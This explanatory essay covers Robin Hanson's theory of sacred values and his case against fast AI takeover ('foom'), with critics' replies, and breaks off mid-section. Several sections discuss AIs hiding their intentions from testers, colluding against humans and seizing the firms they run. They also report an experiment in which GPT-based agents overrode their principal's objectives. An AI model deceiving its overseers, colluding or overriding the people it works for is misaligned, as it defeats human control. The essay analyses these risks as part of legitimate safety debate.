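# Robin Hanson on the sacred, AI risk and policy tradeoffs

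## Hanson's theory of the sacred and why it predicts refused tradeoffs

The economist Robin Hanson holds that groups bind together by treating some things as sacred, and that people then refuse to weigh those things against money, time or other goods. Applied to artificial intelligence, the theory suggests that people who treat preventing an AI catastrophe as sacred will resist cost–benefit analysis of AI policy. Hanson himself keeps his writing on the sacred apart from his writing on AI, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, the list of interviews on his university web page, has a separate heading for each. When he writes about why people fear AI, he points to fear of change and distrust of outsiders. The claim that worry about AI has become sacred is therefore best read as an inference from his theory.

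Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University, best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. That work led him to study the sacred. He explains in *The Sacred*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that many of economists' ideas for improving institutions involve money, and that people kept telling him he must not use money in those ways because of the sacred. In *Deflecting the Sacred*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, he treats the sacred as a barrier that anyone who wants to change the world will run into. He thinks sacred feeling has blocked nuclear power, medical challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment) and "idea futures", his older name for prediction markets, all examples he gives in the blog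 post *Religion Can Divert Sacred Energy*.

### The correlates

Hanson began by collecting "correlates", features that people report as going along with treating something as sacred. His blog listed 62, which are reprinted in *Sacred values of future AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (Hanson 2023), a paper in the journal Seeds of Science, lists 68 and sorts them into seven themes. According to these themes, people value sacred things highly and show it in their emotions and sacrifices. Groups bind together by sharing a view of these things. People set them apart from ordinary things, idealize them, and approach them with intuition and feeling instead of calculation. Concrete objects, such as a love letter, become sacred by contact with the abstract ideal they stand for.

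Something can be sacred in Hanson's sense without being religious. In polls he reports in *Beware Sacred Cows*, religion ranked only fifth among sixteen areas of life, behind family and friends, sex and birth, nature, and education. High value isn't enough to make something sacred either, since a clean floor is good but people don't mind trading it off against other things. Sacralizing something means starting to treat it in the way the correlates describe. Hanson offers these as tendencies, so a sacred thing may lack several of them. They come from what people say about the sacred, and he did not measure how often each one appears among things that people merely value a lot.

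### Why a group would look from afar

Hanson explains the list with two hypotheses. The first comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued in *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* that the sacred serves to hold a community together. On this view, what a group reveres matters less than whether its members all revere the same things in the same way, a point Hanson repeats in *Truly Sacred Things*. Durkheim's hypothesis explains the first three themes well, because a value that unites people should be an important one, and members will want to see each other's devotion to it.

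It is less obvious why unity should require a group to idealize what it holds sacred, or to discourage calculation about it. In *Beware Sacred Cows*, Hanson proposed that groups discourage calculation because it weakens shared commitment, and then draw a sharp line around the sacred to keep that thoughtlessness out of practical life. He soon replaced this explanation with a more ambitious one.

His second hypothesis starts from construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. A person looking at a landscape sees a few large objects nearby in detail and many small, distant ones in little detail. According to the theory, people think about near and distant things in the same way, whether the distance is in time, space, social connection or likelihood. A year before a friend's wedding, people think about love and celebration, but the day before, they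 think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Hanson calls the two styles of thought near mode and far mode. Near mode is detailed and practical, and it allows calculation. Far mode is abstract, intuitive and quick, and it relies on a few general values.

This is normally a sensible division of effort, since what is close usually matters more and is worth the attention. Sacred things are an exception, because people care about them intensely yet think about them in the style suited to things that hardly matter.

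Hanson joins the two hypotheses by proposing that people view the things that unite their group from afar so that they will see them the same way. Suppose one friend is sick and the other is healthy. The patient sees a course of treatment in near mode, with its side effects, its costs and the odds that it will work. The healthy friend sees it in far mode, as medicine, which saves lives. They may well disagree about what the patient should do, which is a problem if medicine is one of the things that unite their group. The disagreement goes away if the patient also sees the treatment in far mode. On the podcast, Hanson gives the similar example of a homeowner who is practical about the garden and cuts down an old tree, which appalls a neighbour who thinks about nature from afar.

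Hanson adds an individual motive, the wish to look properly devoted. Members of a group mostly hear about one another's choices second-hand and judge them from a distance, so someone who wants to look devoted will learn to view their own choices the same way. Hanson also considered the explanation that brains have difficulty storing one value in several forms and so store the most important values abstractly, but he prefers the social explanation.

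### From far mode to refused trades

Several of the correlates matter for policy. People dislike putting money prices on sacred things and dislike giving up any amount of them for more of something mundane. Setting a price requires comparing two goods and deciding how much of one to trade for the other. People thinking in far mode avoid this comparison. When several abstract considerations apply, they tend to assume that these do not conflict, or they pick one and ignore the rest. The same habit explains why people presume that sacred values never conflict. If two of them seem to clash, Hanson says, people may start to doubt that both are really sacred.

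People also prefer discrete rules about the sacred to continuous goals, because thinking about something from a distance simplifies it. It reduces many dimensions to one, then to a few options, and at the limit to a yes or no. "Never do this" needs only a yes or no, while "do less of this until the next reduction isn't worth it" requires quantities that people no longer see. The same simplification plausibly explains the fear of a slippery slope. Someone who sees only two categories sees no stopping point between them, so a small compromise looks like the loss of the whole thing.

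Hanson's theory also predicts that people will resist measuring what they hold sacred. Measuring progress means fixing a definition and then counting, which is near-mode work, but people expect to know the sacred by feeling it.

The theory explains offence at criticism less neatly. Durkheim's half explains most of it, because if a shared view holds a group together, someone who questions the view appears to be leaving or attacking the group. Far mode explains some of it too, because a person who holds a view as a single impression has no separate premises to concede. Hanson reports Callard's observation that students find it easier to reject an argument than to say which part they reject, especially when the topic is sacred.

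The prediction that people will refuse to calculate tradeoffs thus rests mainly on the second hypothesis, about far mode. Durkheim's account alone would predict only strong feeling and displays of loyalty that require sacrifice.

### Medicine

Hanson's standard example is American medicine, on which the United States spends about 18% of its GDP. Patients seldom ask about a doctor's track record or incentives, and they treat doctors much as earlier societies treated priests. They sort treatments into good and bad and think everyone should get the good ones whatever the cost, although treatments vary continuously in how much health they buy per dollar. Hanson argues that this reverence defeats its own purpose. He said on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting that people put more effort into what they hold sacred and get less of it per unit of effort.

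His evidence comes from randomized trials of health coverage. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned American families either to free care or to plans that charged them part of the cost. The families with free care used considerably more of it. The average participant ended up about as healthy on either type of plan, although poorer people with high blood pressure did better with free care. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After about two years, researchers found that coverage had increased the use of care and reduced depression and financial strain, but had not significantly changed blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar in statistical terms.

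Hanson concludes that medicine at the margin does almost nothing for health. Critics, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, interpret the same trials differently. The experimenters varied insurance, not treatment, and relatively few participants were seriously ill, so a worthwhile benefit could have failed to reach statistical significance.

Even if Hanson is right about the margin, reverence is only one possible cause. Insurance hides prices from patients, and few patients can judge the quality of what they are buying. Those two facts would produce heavy spending and little shopping around even in a society that held nothing sacred, so medicine illustrates the theory well but doesn't test it.

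In the same conversation, Callard also suggested, more philosophically, that people who revere medicine may be showing respect for it rather than trying to get as much health as possible. If so, a calculating approach would replace their aim rather than help them achieve it. Hanson came close to agreeing. He said that people who rush to help a cute, furry animal are in a reverential frame of mind, and aren't counting how many such animals there are or comparing them with ugly ones. He still regards the worse results as a real loss. He grants that a group gets unity and motivation in return, though one commenter on *Sacred values of future AIs* argues that his model ignores obvious benefits of treating things as sacred.

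### Experiments on taboo tradeoffs

Psychologists had tested people's reactions to such trades long before Hanson wrote about them. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary values. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as a life against money, while a tragic tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other.

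In their second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs health care management at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, he could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the $1,000,000 on other hospital needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or agonized for a long time, and whether he saved Johnny. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions and rated the decision on seven-point scales, such as how immoral, foolish, unfair or disgusting it was. The researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score.

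| What Robert chose | Outrage after a quick decision | Outrage after a slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: the hospital's other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo: Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic: the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic: Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

In the second row, Robert saves the child in both cases, yet outrage more than doubles if he had to think about it. Participants objected to the weighing itself, as well as to the outcome. Those who had read a taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who had read a tragic one (4.88 versus 4.06 on a seven-point scale), as if to reaffirm the value that someone had questioned.

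An earlier experiment in the same paper bears on Durkheim's point that different groups revere different things. Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political organizations and asked them about routine purchases, such as food or house cleaning, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Taboo purchases drew much more outrage, averaging 4.48 against 2.68 for routine ones. The libertarians barely reacted, but there were only twelve of them.

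These results are good evidence that people reject certain trades and want to punish those who consider them. They are weaker evidence of what people do with their own money, because they come from observers judging an invented official. Tetlock and colleagues similarly caution that people's actual choices may contradict their high-sounding declarations.

The tragic cases fit Hanson's account rather badly. If people must rely on feeling in sacred matters and presume that sacred values never conflict, then a man who deliberates at length between two children should disturb them, but they thought better of him for it. Hanson could fairly answer that solemn reflection is not calculation, but then the money would seem to offend people more than the thinking does.

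### Whether distance explains the refusal

People may refuse a trade for reasons other than far mode. Tetlock and colleagues explain their results without appealing to distance. They argue that part of being a friend or a parent is not putting a price on the friend or the child, so making the comparison already damages the relationship.

Handfield (2019), in *The coevolution of sacred value and religion*, offers three more explanations, all evolutionary. First, when someone declines an offer for a piece of land, the would-be buyer learns that the land is worth more than it seemed, which makes seizing it more tempting. By refusing with outrage, the owner warns that seizure would meet strong resistance. Second, outrage can make it dangerous for bystanders to dissent from a group's norms. Third, an absolute commitment takes sacrifice to keep, which makes it a believable sign that a person will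 cooperate. The last two explanations resemble Durkheim's idea, but neither requires anyone to see anything from afar. Handfield also cites a finding that people perceive events central to their sacred values as closer in time, the opposite of what Hanson's title suggests.

Recent replications have cast serious doubt on construal level theory, which Hanson described on the podcast as a well worked-out area with "very robust experimental results". In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested its basic claim, that greater distance leads people to describe actions by their purpose more than by their concrete steps, on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally,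 and unlikelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had an effect opposite to the one predicted, at −0.27, but this shrank to about zero once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the questionnaire. A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19 of them failed to replicate.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the multilab study's results to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations of distance, and reports a new study that found an effect for time. This may save part of the theory, but it helps Hanson's argument less, because the distance between a patient and a healthy friend is social, and social distance fared worst of the four kinds tested.

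Hanson has two fallbacks if the construal account is wrong. He has remarked that other theories that divide the mind into two styles of thought make similar predictions, but they must still explain why the patient and the friend would use different styles. The better option is probably to rely on differences in information. A patient knows more about the treatment than a friend does, and a group that wants agreement may still settle on a simple view that everyone can share. This version is more modest, and it gives less reason to expect the full combination of binary rules, slippery slopes and distaste for numbers.

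Refusals are also less firm than the word "sacred" implies. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo tradeoff often accept it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. If Robert's million dollars would save other patients, the choice is between lives, and people can accept it. Refusals weaken further when the tradeoff involves risk. Handfield points out that the owner of a holy object may reject every offer to destroy it, but will not spend without limit to make its destruction slightly less likely. At some point the owner will find the next safeguard too expensive, which implies a price for the object.

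## Hanson's case against foom fears since 2022, and the replies

The value of a safeguard depends partly on how likely the harm is, and Hanson thinks the AI catastrophe that people fear most is very unlikely. Most respondents to a poll of his Twitter followers said their main fear was foom, in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before others can react. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began arguing about foom in 2008 on the blog they then shared, and the institute published their exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

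As language models improved, some people urged Hanson to reconsider. He instead restated his case in the blog posts *Foom Update* (May 2022), *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022) and *AI Risk Again* (March 2023). He also explained it at length to the podcast host Richard Hanania, who published the conversation in March 2023 as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

### What foom requires

The feared system starts out weak and under its owners' control. Within days or weeks it becomes more capable than all humans and all other computers combined. Hanson argues that several things must happen together for this to lead to disaster:

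- One project finds an innovation that hugely improves its system at nearly every important task, and keeps rivals from using it.
- The system grows so fast, or hides its intentions so well, that its owners don't stop it.
- It manages its own enormous internal organization far better than large firms manage theirs.
- It is an agent with its own plans, and not just a tool.
- Its goals change radically as it grows, although its owners had tested it and found it aligned, meaning that its goals and behaviour fit what they wanted.

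He thinks such an innovation would be extraordinary because most innovations help one industry or region a little. Locomotives, for example, got faster and more efficient fairly steadily, with an occasional jump. Hanson explains the pattern with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's idea that most useful knowledge is specific. Running a coal plant takes some knowledge of thermodynamics, but much more of that plant, its pipes and its staff. A discovery that improved all thinking at once would have to be far more general than almost anything people have learned. Even the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which Hanson considers the three biggest innovations in history, sped up large parts of the world together.

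The arrival of humans fits this argument less well than the other two. Hanson wrote in a 2019 post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that earlier species could not share innovations well, so humans mostly displaced them. Someone who fears foom could reply that humans may be equally unable to use what a far more capable AI discovers. Hanson expects people to own AIs and take advice from them, which would put people in a better position than those earlier species.

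He also doubts that intelligence lets a system improve itself quickly. He told Hanania that an ordinary firm like Walmart is already a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than any single person. Walmart also tries to improve itself, but it does so slowly, and having a hundred thousand employees doesn't make it grow a hundred thousand times faster. Doubling the number of researchers wouldn't necessarily double economic growth, so Hanson sees no reason to expect researchers who think twice as fast to double it. Much of the work is trying things out in the world, which takes time however fast the computer runs.

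His case on the remaining conditions rests mostly on experience with existing software. Nearly all useful computer systems are specialized tools. He wrote in *Foom Update* that the AI systems of 2022 had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He called this weak evidence because he thought much more advanced AI was still a long way off.

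When Hanania asked how likely it was that Yudkowsky was completely right and that disaster would come soon, Hanson answered "less than 1%". He lowered this to "much less than one percent" in a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, which readers discussed in the LessWrong thread *What are reasonable AI fears*. He argued that the scenario combines too many unlikely assumptions.

Hanson did not give a probability for each assumption, and their combined probability depends heavily on how they are related. If five assumptions were independent and each had a 30% chance, the chance of all five holding would be about 0.2%. If the first had a 30% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance once the earlier ones held, it would be about 12%. Hanson's critics think the assumptions are related in this second way. One argues in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, that a superintelligent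 system could build its own economy and would find it easy to coordinate itself. The same critic expects that even a system that didn't look like an agent would be a small modification away from being one. A commenter in the Quillette thread rejects the assumption that the system's goals must change as it grows, because they may have been wrong from the start.

A commenter under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, evidently Hanson, rightly pointed out that a system becomes superintelligent only after it has grown, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. Another commenter answered that owners could easily miss it anyway, because AI developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous and no automatic way to stop training when a model acquired them.

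### The growth forecast and the bomb

Hanson does expect AI to be important. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, growing nearly 5% a year. In *AI Risk Again*, he predicts that sometime in the next few centuries, a transition lasting roughly a decade will leave it doubling every few months or faster. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of this transition, perhaps in the form of "ems", computer emulations of human brains. He notes that fully automated factories could already double their output in a few months, and he thinks another, even faster period of growth might begin a year or two after the first.

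The forecast extends a pattern from the earlier transitions to farming and industry. Hanson uses it to argue against foom, because a decade would give the owners of AI systems plenty of time to find alignment problems through ordinary testing.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* attacks this inference with an analogy. To find out whether a single 100-megaton nuclear bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, someone would work out what the blast and its aftermath would do. They would not be reassured that a catastrophe lasting minutes would break the historical pattern of economic transitions lasting years. The critic asks how anyone can know when a growth trend applies without first working out by other means what the thing in question will do.

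This is a fair objection to treating the decade as a safety margin. A trend in how fast whole economies change is poor evidence about how fast one machine could change, and there have been very few such transitions. But the bomb analogy relies on physicists' knowledge of what a bomb does, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a self-improving AI. In what is evidently his reply, Hanson complains that the critic offers no other basis for estimating the rate and appeals only to uncertainty. The critic responded that the space of possible AI designs contains fairly simple ones that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. This argument is a reason to take foom seriously, but it doesn't make it probable.

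### Ordinary testing and a deceptive system

Hanson is confident in testing because of how businesses already treat their software. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he writes that if an AI that scheduled cars for a taxi firm stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it.

Several commenters under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* thought this far too generous to software companies. One mentioned Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that most of the internet relied on, which programmers missed for about two years. They missed another serious flaw, Log4Shell, for about seven. These were accidents, and a system trying to deceive its testers would presumably be harder to catch. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI would have no reason to hurt a company's revenue before it was ready to take over. The taxi firm would catch a system that did its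 job badly, but it could miss a hostile one that did its job well until then.

Hanson addresses deception more directly in the Quillette essay. People also deceive when they can get away with it, he writes, so we test them in unusual situations and monitor them more closely when circumstances change. He thinks we can do the same with AIs. A critic in *What are reasonable AI fears* objects that methods that work on dishonest humans won't restrain a sufficiently capable machine. Hanson's point about the order of events helps him here, since a system might have to attempt deception before it was good at it, and its owners could then catch it. But the owners would still have to act on what they found. One commenter imagines a company whose safeguards halt a training run, but whose managers test the model, see nothing wrong, and carry on.

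### Catastrophes that need no foom

A reader of the Quillette essay pointed out that many people who fear an AI catastrophe don't expect foom. Hanson gave his figure of less than 1% in answer to a question about Yudkowsky's prediction, so it doesn't cover their scenarios and isn't his overall probability that AI will cause human extinction.

His main answer to slower scenarios is competition. Armies limit one another, and workers can leave an employer who exploits them. AIs that take over such roles will face rival AIs, and humans will have AI advisers. Some AIs might still seize the firms they run, but owners already face the risk of coups by human managers. If each firm is a small part of the world, a coup in one does little harm to everyone else. Where losing control could hurt bystanders, as with cars or planes, Hanson would require owners to carry liability insurance.

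In *Linkpost*, a discussion of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a critic replies that the AIs might cooperate against humans. Many could be copies of one model and share its goals. Even AIs with different goals might find it easiest to agree on excluding humans, just as European colonizers conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

The critic imagines an island, Atlantis, whose people trade with Europeans from 1500. The Atlanteans use European technology and hire European workers, but their religion forbids them to learn how any of the technology works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The Europeans arrived as servants and the change was gradual, so Hanson's reasoning suggests that the Atlanteans are safe. The critic finds this incredible and expects the Atlanteans to lose their power or their lives long before 1800.

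A reply, again evidently by Hanson, grants that AIs could become powerful but doubts that they would naturally unite against humans. The critic had also compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans, and the reply was that horses didn't build humans or raise each one to serve a particular horse. The Europeans in the story also share an origin and way of life, which AIs from competing firms might not. But firms that train similar models in similar ways may produce AIs with a great deal in common. Hanson's evidence about the size of innovations can't settle this, because it bears mainly on how quickly AIs will improve, not on whom they will side with.

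### Law, values and smarter agents

Hanson's picture of competing AIs depends on the AIs obeying rules. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post, he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. He says they would care about prices, having people they like nearby, and above all whether the inhabitants would rob them. They wouldn't compare surveys of the inhabitants' values. He concludes that people should want capable, law-abiding robots, and shouldn't worry much about what the robots want as long as they get it by trade.

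A retired person depends on neighbours who could easily take everything, so the analogy works only if there is a reason they don't. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that robots that agreed to rob one group would have to fear being next. Victims who were well integrated into society would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or persuade the plotters to choose someone else. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, he sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate the retired.

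*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, begins with the suspicion that law would protect humans only while AIs were about as weak as humans, but reports that this argument partly changed its author's mind. The argument needs many AIs of roughly similar power, and humans who stay useful or connected enough that an attack on them would disturb everyone else. A single dominant system would have no equals to deter it, so law would not protect humans against foom.

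Hanson also draws on economists' work on principal-agent problems, in which someone (the principal) hires an agent whose knowledge and actions they can't fully observe. The agent can then keep some extra benefit for itself, which economists call agency rent. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replies to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears a gradual loss of control as AIs get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, at the expense of what people really want. Hanson answers that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things equal. He thinks a twelve-year-old king, for example, would probably do better with smarter ministers. He adds that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents still come out modest.

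But other things may not be equal. Hanson lists hidden actions and coordination with other agents among the things that make agents hard to control, and a more intelligent AI would plausibly be better at both. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a detailed study of his argument, finds that economists have examined situations very different from those AI researchers worry about, so their results don't transfer easily. Principal-agent theory can still help describe the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) applies it, together with the law of agency, to AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement.

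A comment under Hanson's post cites a little direct evidence, an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023). Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This shows that the conflict between agent and principal is real, but it hardly tests whether greater intelligence makes it worse.

### Whether to wait

Hanson is more confident about timing than about the risk itself. He told Hanania that even if there is a serious problem, now is not the time to work on it. People in 1500 could have done little to prepare for tanks or multinational corporations, because they knew none of the details. Money invested now will pay for more research later, when there is a concrete system to study, and until then people should watch for such a system and be ready to act. He gave AI Impacts much the same advice in 2019, in *Conversation with Robin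 Hanson*. He also fears that regulation could largely stop AI, as he thinks it did nuclear power.

Hanson's critics complain that he misstates why they won't wait. He writes in the Quillette essay that they want "stronger guarantees now" instead of dealing with problems once they understand them better. A commenter in *What are reasonable AI fears* replies that Yudkowsky and others have given reasons for the hurry. If the first dangerous system can kill everyone, there may be no second try in which to use what people learn from it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the same complaint about his comparison with the year 1500, when nobody faced a threat of extinction within a decade or two. It also objects to his remark that worriers argue from "any tiny risk", since most of them put the risk at 5% or more.

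These complaints are mostly justified, but they don't answer part of Hanson's argument. In *Linkpost*, a comment evidently by him says that even if AI is only a few decades away, work on it now is worth doing only if it is useful and beats investing the money. One response is to prepare institutions as well as technical controls. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and recommends starting early to design institutions for areas such as the rights of digital beings.

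### The dispute in late 2026

In 2023 Hanson told Hanania that ChatGPT was "just not close" to doing most of what a human mind can do. He says bursts of excitement about automation have come about every 30 years since the 1930s. He left graduate school in the 1980s to work on AI during one of them. He expected the current burst to fade and another to follow in 30 years.

So far it hasn't faded, and AI systems have changed. Kolt describes a shift from models that produce content to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement and can navigate the internet on their own. Hanson had counted agency among the unlikely conditions for foom, but that condition now looks much easier to meet, as a commenter in *What are reasonable AI fears* had predicted.

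Hanson also argued that foom takes more than agency. In a note he added to *AI Risk Again* a few days after publishing it, he considered the suggestion that models like ChatGPT would match human performance with enough data and hardware, and would learn to act, not just write. He answered that such a system would have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI system even to attempt foom, and that it might still fail.

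Forethought expects a century of progress in a decade, which likewise depends on AI that can replace human researchers. Skill at AI research is therefore a better warning sign than skill at conversation. Forethought's forecast is still far slower than foom, which would take days or weeks, so it leaves people some time to react.

The two sides also disagree about dates. In *Linkpost*, the critic who imagined Atlantis wrote that by around 2027 chatbots would probably become strategic agents with superhuman skill at persuasion and coding. The critic added that, unless people prepared well, a coalition of AIs would have a firm grip on the world's future before about 2030. Hanson's timetable puts the next burst of concern around 2053. The arrival of capable agents by 2026 fits the critic's timetable better than Hanson's, though it is not evidence that a coalition will form.

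The spread of agents does little to challenge Hanson's other premises. More than one company has built agents, which fits his expectation of competing suppliers, and nothing about them shows that one project could get far ahead of all its rivals. Their spread also doesn't show whether an AI's goals will change radically as it grows, or whether AIs will respect human property.

Hanson's advice to wait has held up less well than his case against foom. Waiting made most sense if dangerous systems were decades away and would be very different from existing ones. By his own rule, people should turn to the problem once they can study something close to the system they fear. An agent that does complex tasks largely on its own is much closer to that system than the chatbot he was discussing in 2023.

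## Hanson's account of AI fear as fear of change, 2023 to 2026

Hanson thinks that an AI catastrophe is unlikely and that many people fear one because they fear change and distrust minds unlike their own. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a blog post from May 2023, he quotes a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov also found that 69% seemed to support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

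Hanson began by explaining AI fear as fear of change, in a blog post shortly before his Quillette essay of April 2023. After four decades among futurists and their audiences, he had noticed that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail. *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of brain emulations, made many of them deeply uncomfortable. People usually protect themselves by assuming that such visions are science fiction. Hanson thinks people could no longer do this once language models like ChatGPT appeared, because anyone who talked to one could imagine AIs in many important roles.

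### Descendants who would be unaligned anyway

In the same post, Hanson argues that the future was never going to be aligned with present values, even without AI. He starts from three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
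- Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If culture changed fifty times faster than it does now, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do at the present rate. People alive today could then come into conflict with descendants who are more powerful and hold very different values.

Hanson thinks this is close to what people fear from foom, but he lists three differences. In foom, the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, though he doubts this matters much. Change is also much faster, which he finds implausible. Finally, a single AI takes over instead of a whole world changing together, so the property rights of "obsolete humans" are less likely to survive. He concedes that older minds have a better chance of a peaceful retirement without foom, but he doesn't think they can count on it.

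One reader objected that Hanson had left out the main difference, that all humans die in foom. Hanson partly answers this in a note he added to the post. He argues that anyone who thinks AIs would be far less aligned than human descendants must also believe that those descendants, however fast their culture changes, would be far less likely to kill their elders, and he asks readers how sure they are of that. Many could reasonably say they are fairly sure, because the young in every generation have been strong enough to kill the old and have very seldom done so on a large scale. However, no generation has lived through change as fast as he predicts.

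The third assumption is less secure without AI. Hanson bases it on past trends and theory, and he says in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that he expects change to accelerate even without AI. But he also considers AI the most likely cause of the coming jump in growth, so a future without it might change more slowly than the one he describes. Emulated humans might speed up change instead, but many people would count them as a kind of AI. The second assumption is also open to doubt, since an economy can double by building more of the same factories without its people's values changing as much.

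Hanson believes that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. About fifty years ago, he says, the public thought it saw a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly and "basically voted no". He says much the same happened more recently with the genetic engineering of humans. If change has been good overall, he argues, that is partly because most people didn't know where it was heading. He therefore warns that a public that suddenly sees the AI future clearly may stop it, then stop the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

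Another reader replied that he and his friends generally welcome new technology and fear AI because they have analysed its dangers. This is a good defence of people like Yudkowsky, since a general fear of change would lead them to oppose many technologies, and they mostly don't. Hanson's diagnosis seems more plausible for members of the public who had thought little about AI before they tried a chatbot.

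### From fear of change to othering

In the Quillette essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson describes "othering" as marking out groups for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He thinks people do this to AIs for two reasons. Some recoil from the idea of a metal mind. People also fear change, and they know so little about future AIs that they can imagine almost anything.

Hanson says othering helps a group present a united front when it expects a conflict, because its members refuse to deal with outsiders in the ways they deal with each other, such as trading, negotiating and exchanging ideas. But he thinks the last few centuries have shown that people usually do better by trading with their enemies. Othering could even bring about the violence people fear, because enslaved AIs might revolt. Hanson thinks the main danger is that people will be too afraid to free them. He expects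 competition among easily copied AIs to keep their wages near subsistence, so freeing them would cost their owners little.

By May 2023 Hanson had made othering his main explanation of AI fear. He was struck by how little the two sides in the AI debate persuade each other. Ezra Karger of the Chicago Federal Reserve and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied taboo tradeoffs, had asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction, to estimate the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median estimate was 3.9% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Hanson had heard a rumour that the same exercise also covered nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, and that AI was the only topic on which the gap stayed so wide after long discussion.

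He then held more than a dozen conversations with people who had thought about AI risk. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he concludes that the single factor that best explains their differences is how partial they feel toward humans over AIs. People who are partial to their own race or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and to believe that each side has a fixed essence. Hanson sees the same pattern in those most partial to humans, who expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together. They also expect future humans to stay within the bounds of some human core, and they credit today's peace to human goodwill, while Hanson credits law and competition.

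He suspects that evolution is behind this. On his account, people evolved to favour particular "fertile factions", apparently groups that helped them leave descendants, and their minds generalised this into favouring their own side more strongly the stranger the other side feels. AI feels about as strange as anything can. Hanson admits that he may differ from most people because he is on the autistic spectrum, which plausibly makes him less horrified by unusual styles of thought.

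Hanson's evidence is that these opinions go together, which he says would otherwise be puzzling. But a single factual belief could produce the whole cluster without any partiality. Someone who believes, for good or bad reasons, that AIs will have alien values will naturally also expect them to deceive people and see less reason to trust them with power. Hanson allows that seeing differences can cause othering as well as the reverse, but he offers no way to tell how strong each effect is. He also judged the pattern from his own conversations and did not measure it.

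The persistent gap between experts and superforecasters also has a simpler explanation. A commenter on the post pointed out that history and science provide facts about nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide that can bring people's estimates together, and there is little like that for AI. The direction of the gap seems at first to contradict Hanson's account, because people who work on AI should find it less strange than forecasters do, and so fear it less. But some of them may have chosen the field because they already thought AI was dangerous or important.

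Hanson was still using the idea on 25 September 2026, when he published *Don't Other AIs*. He opens it by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarize how humans usually "other" outsiders.

### Whether the extra fear is arbitrary

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's charge in three steps:

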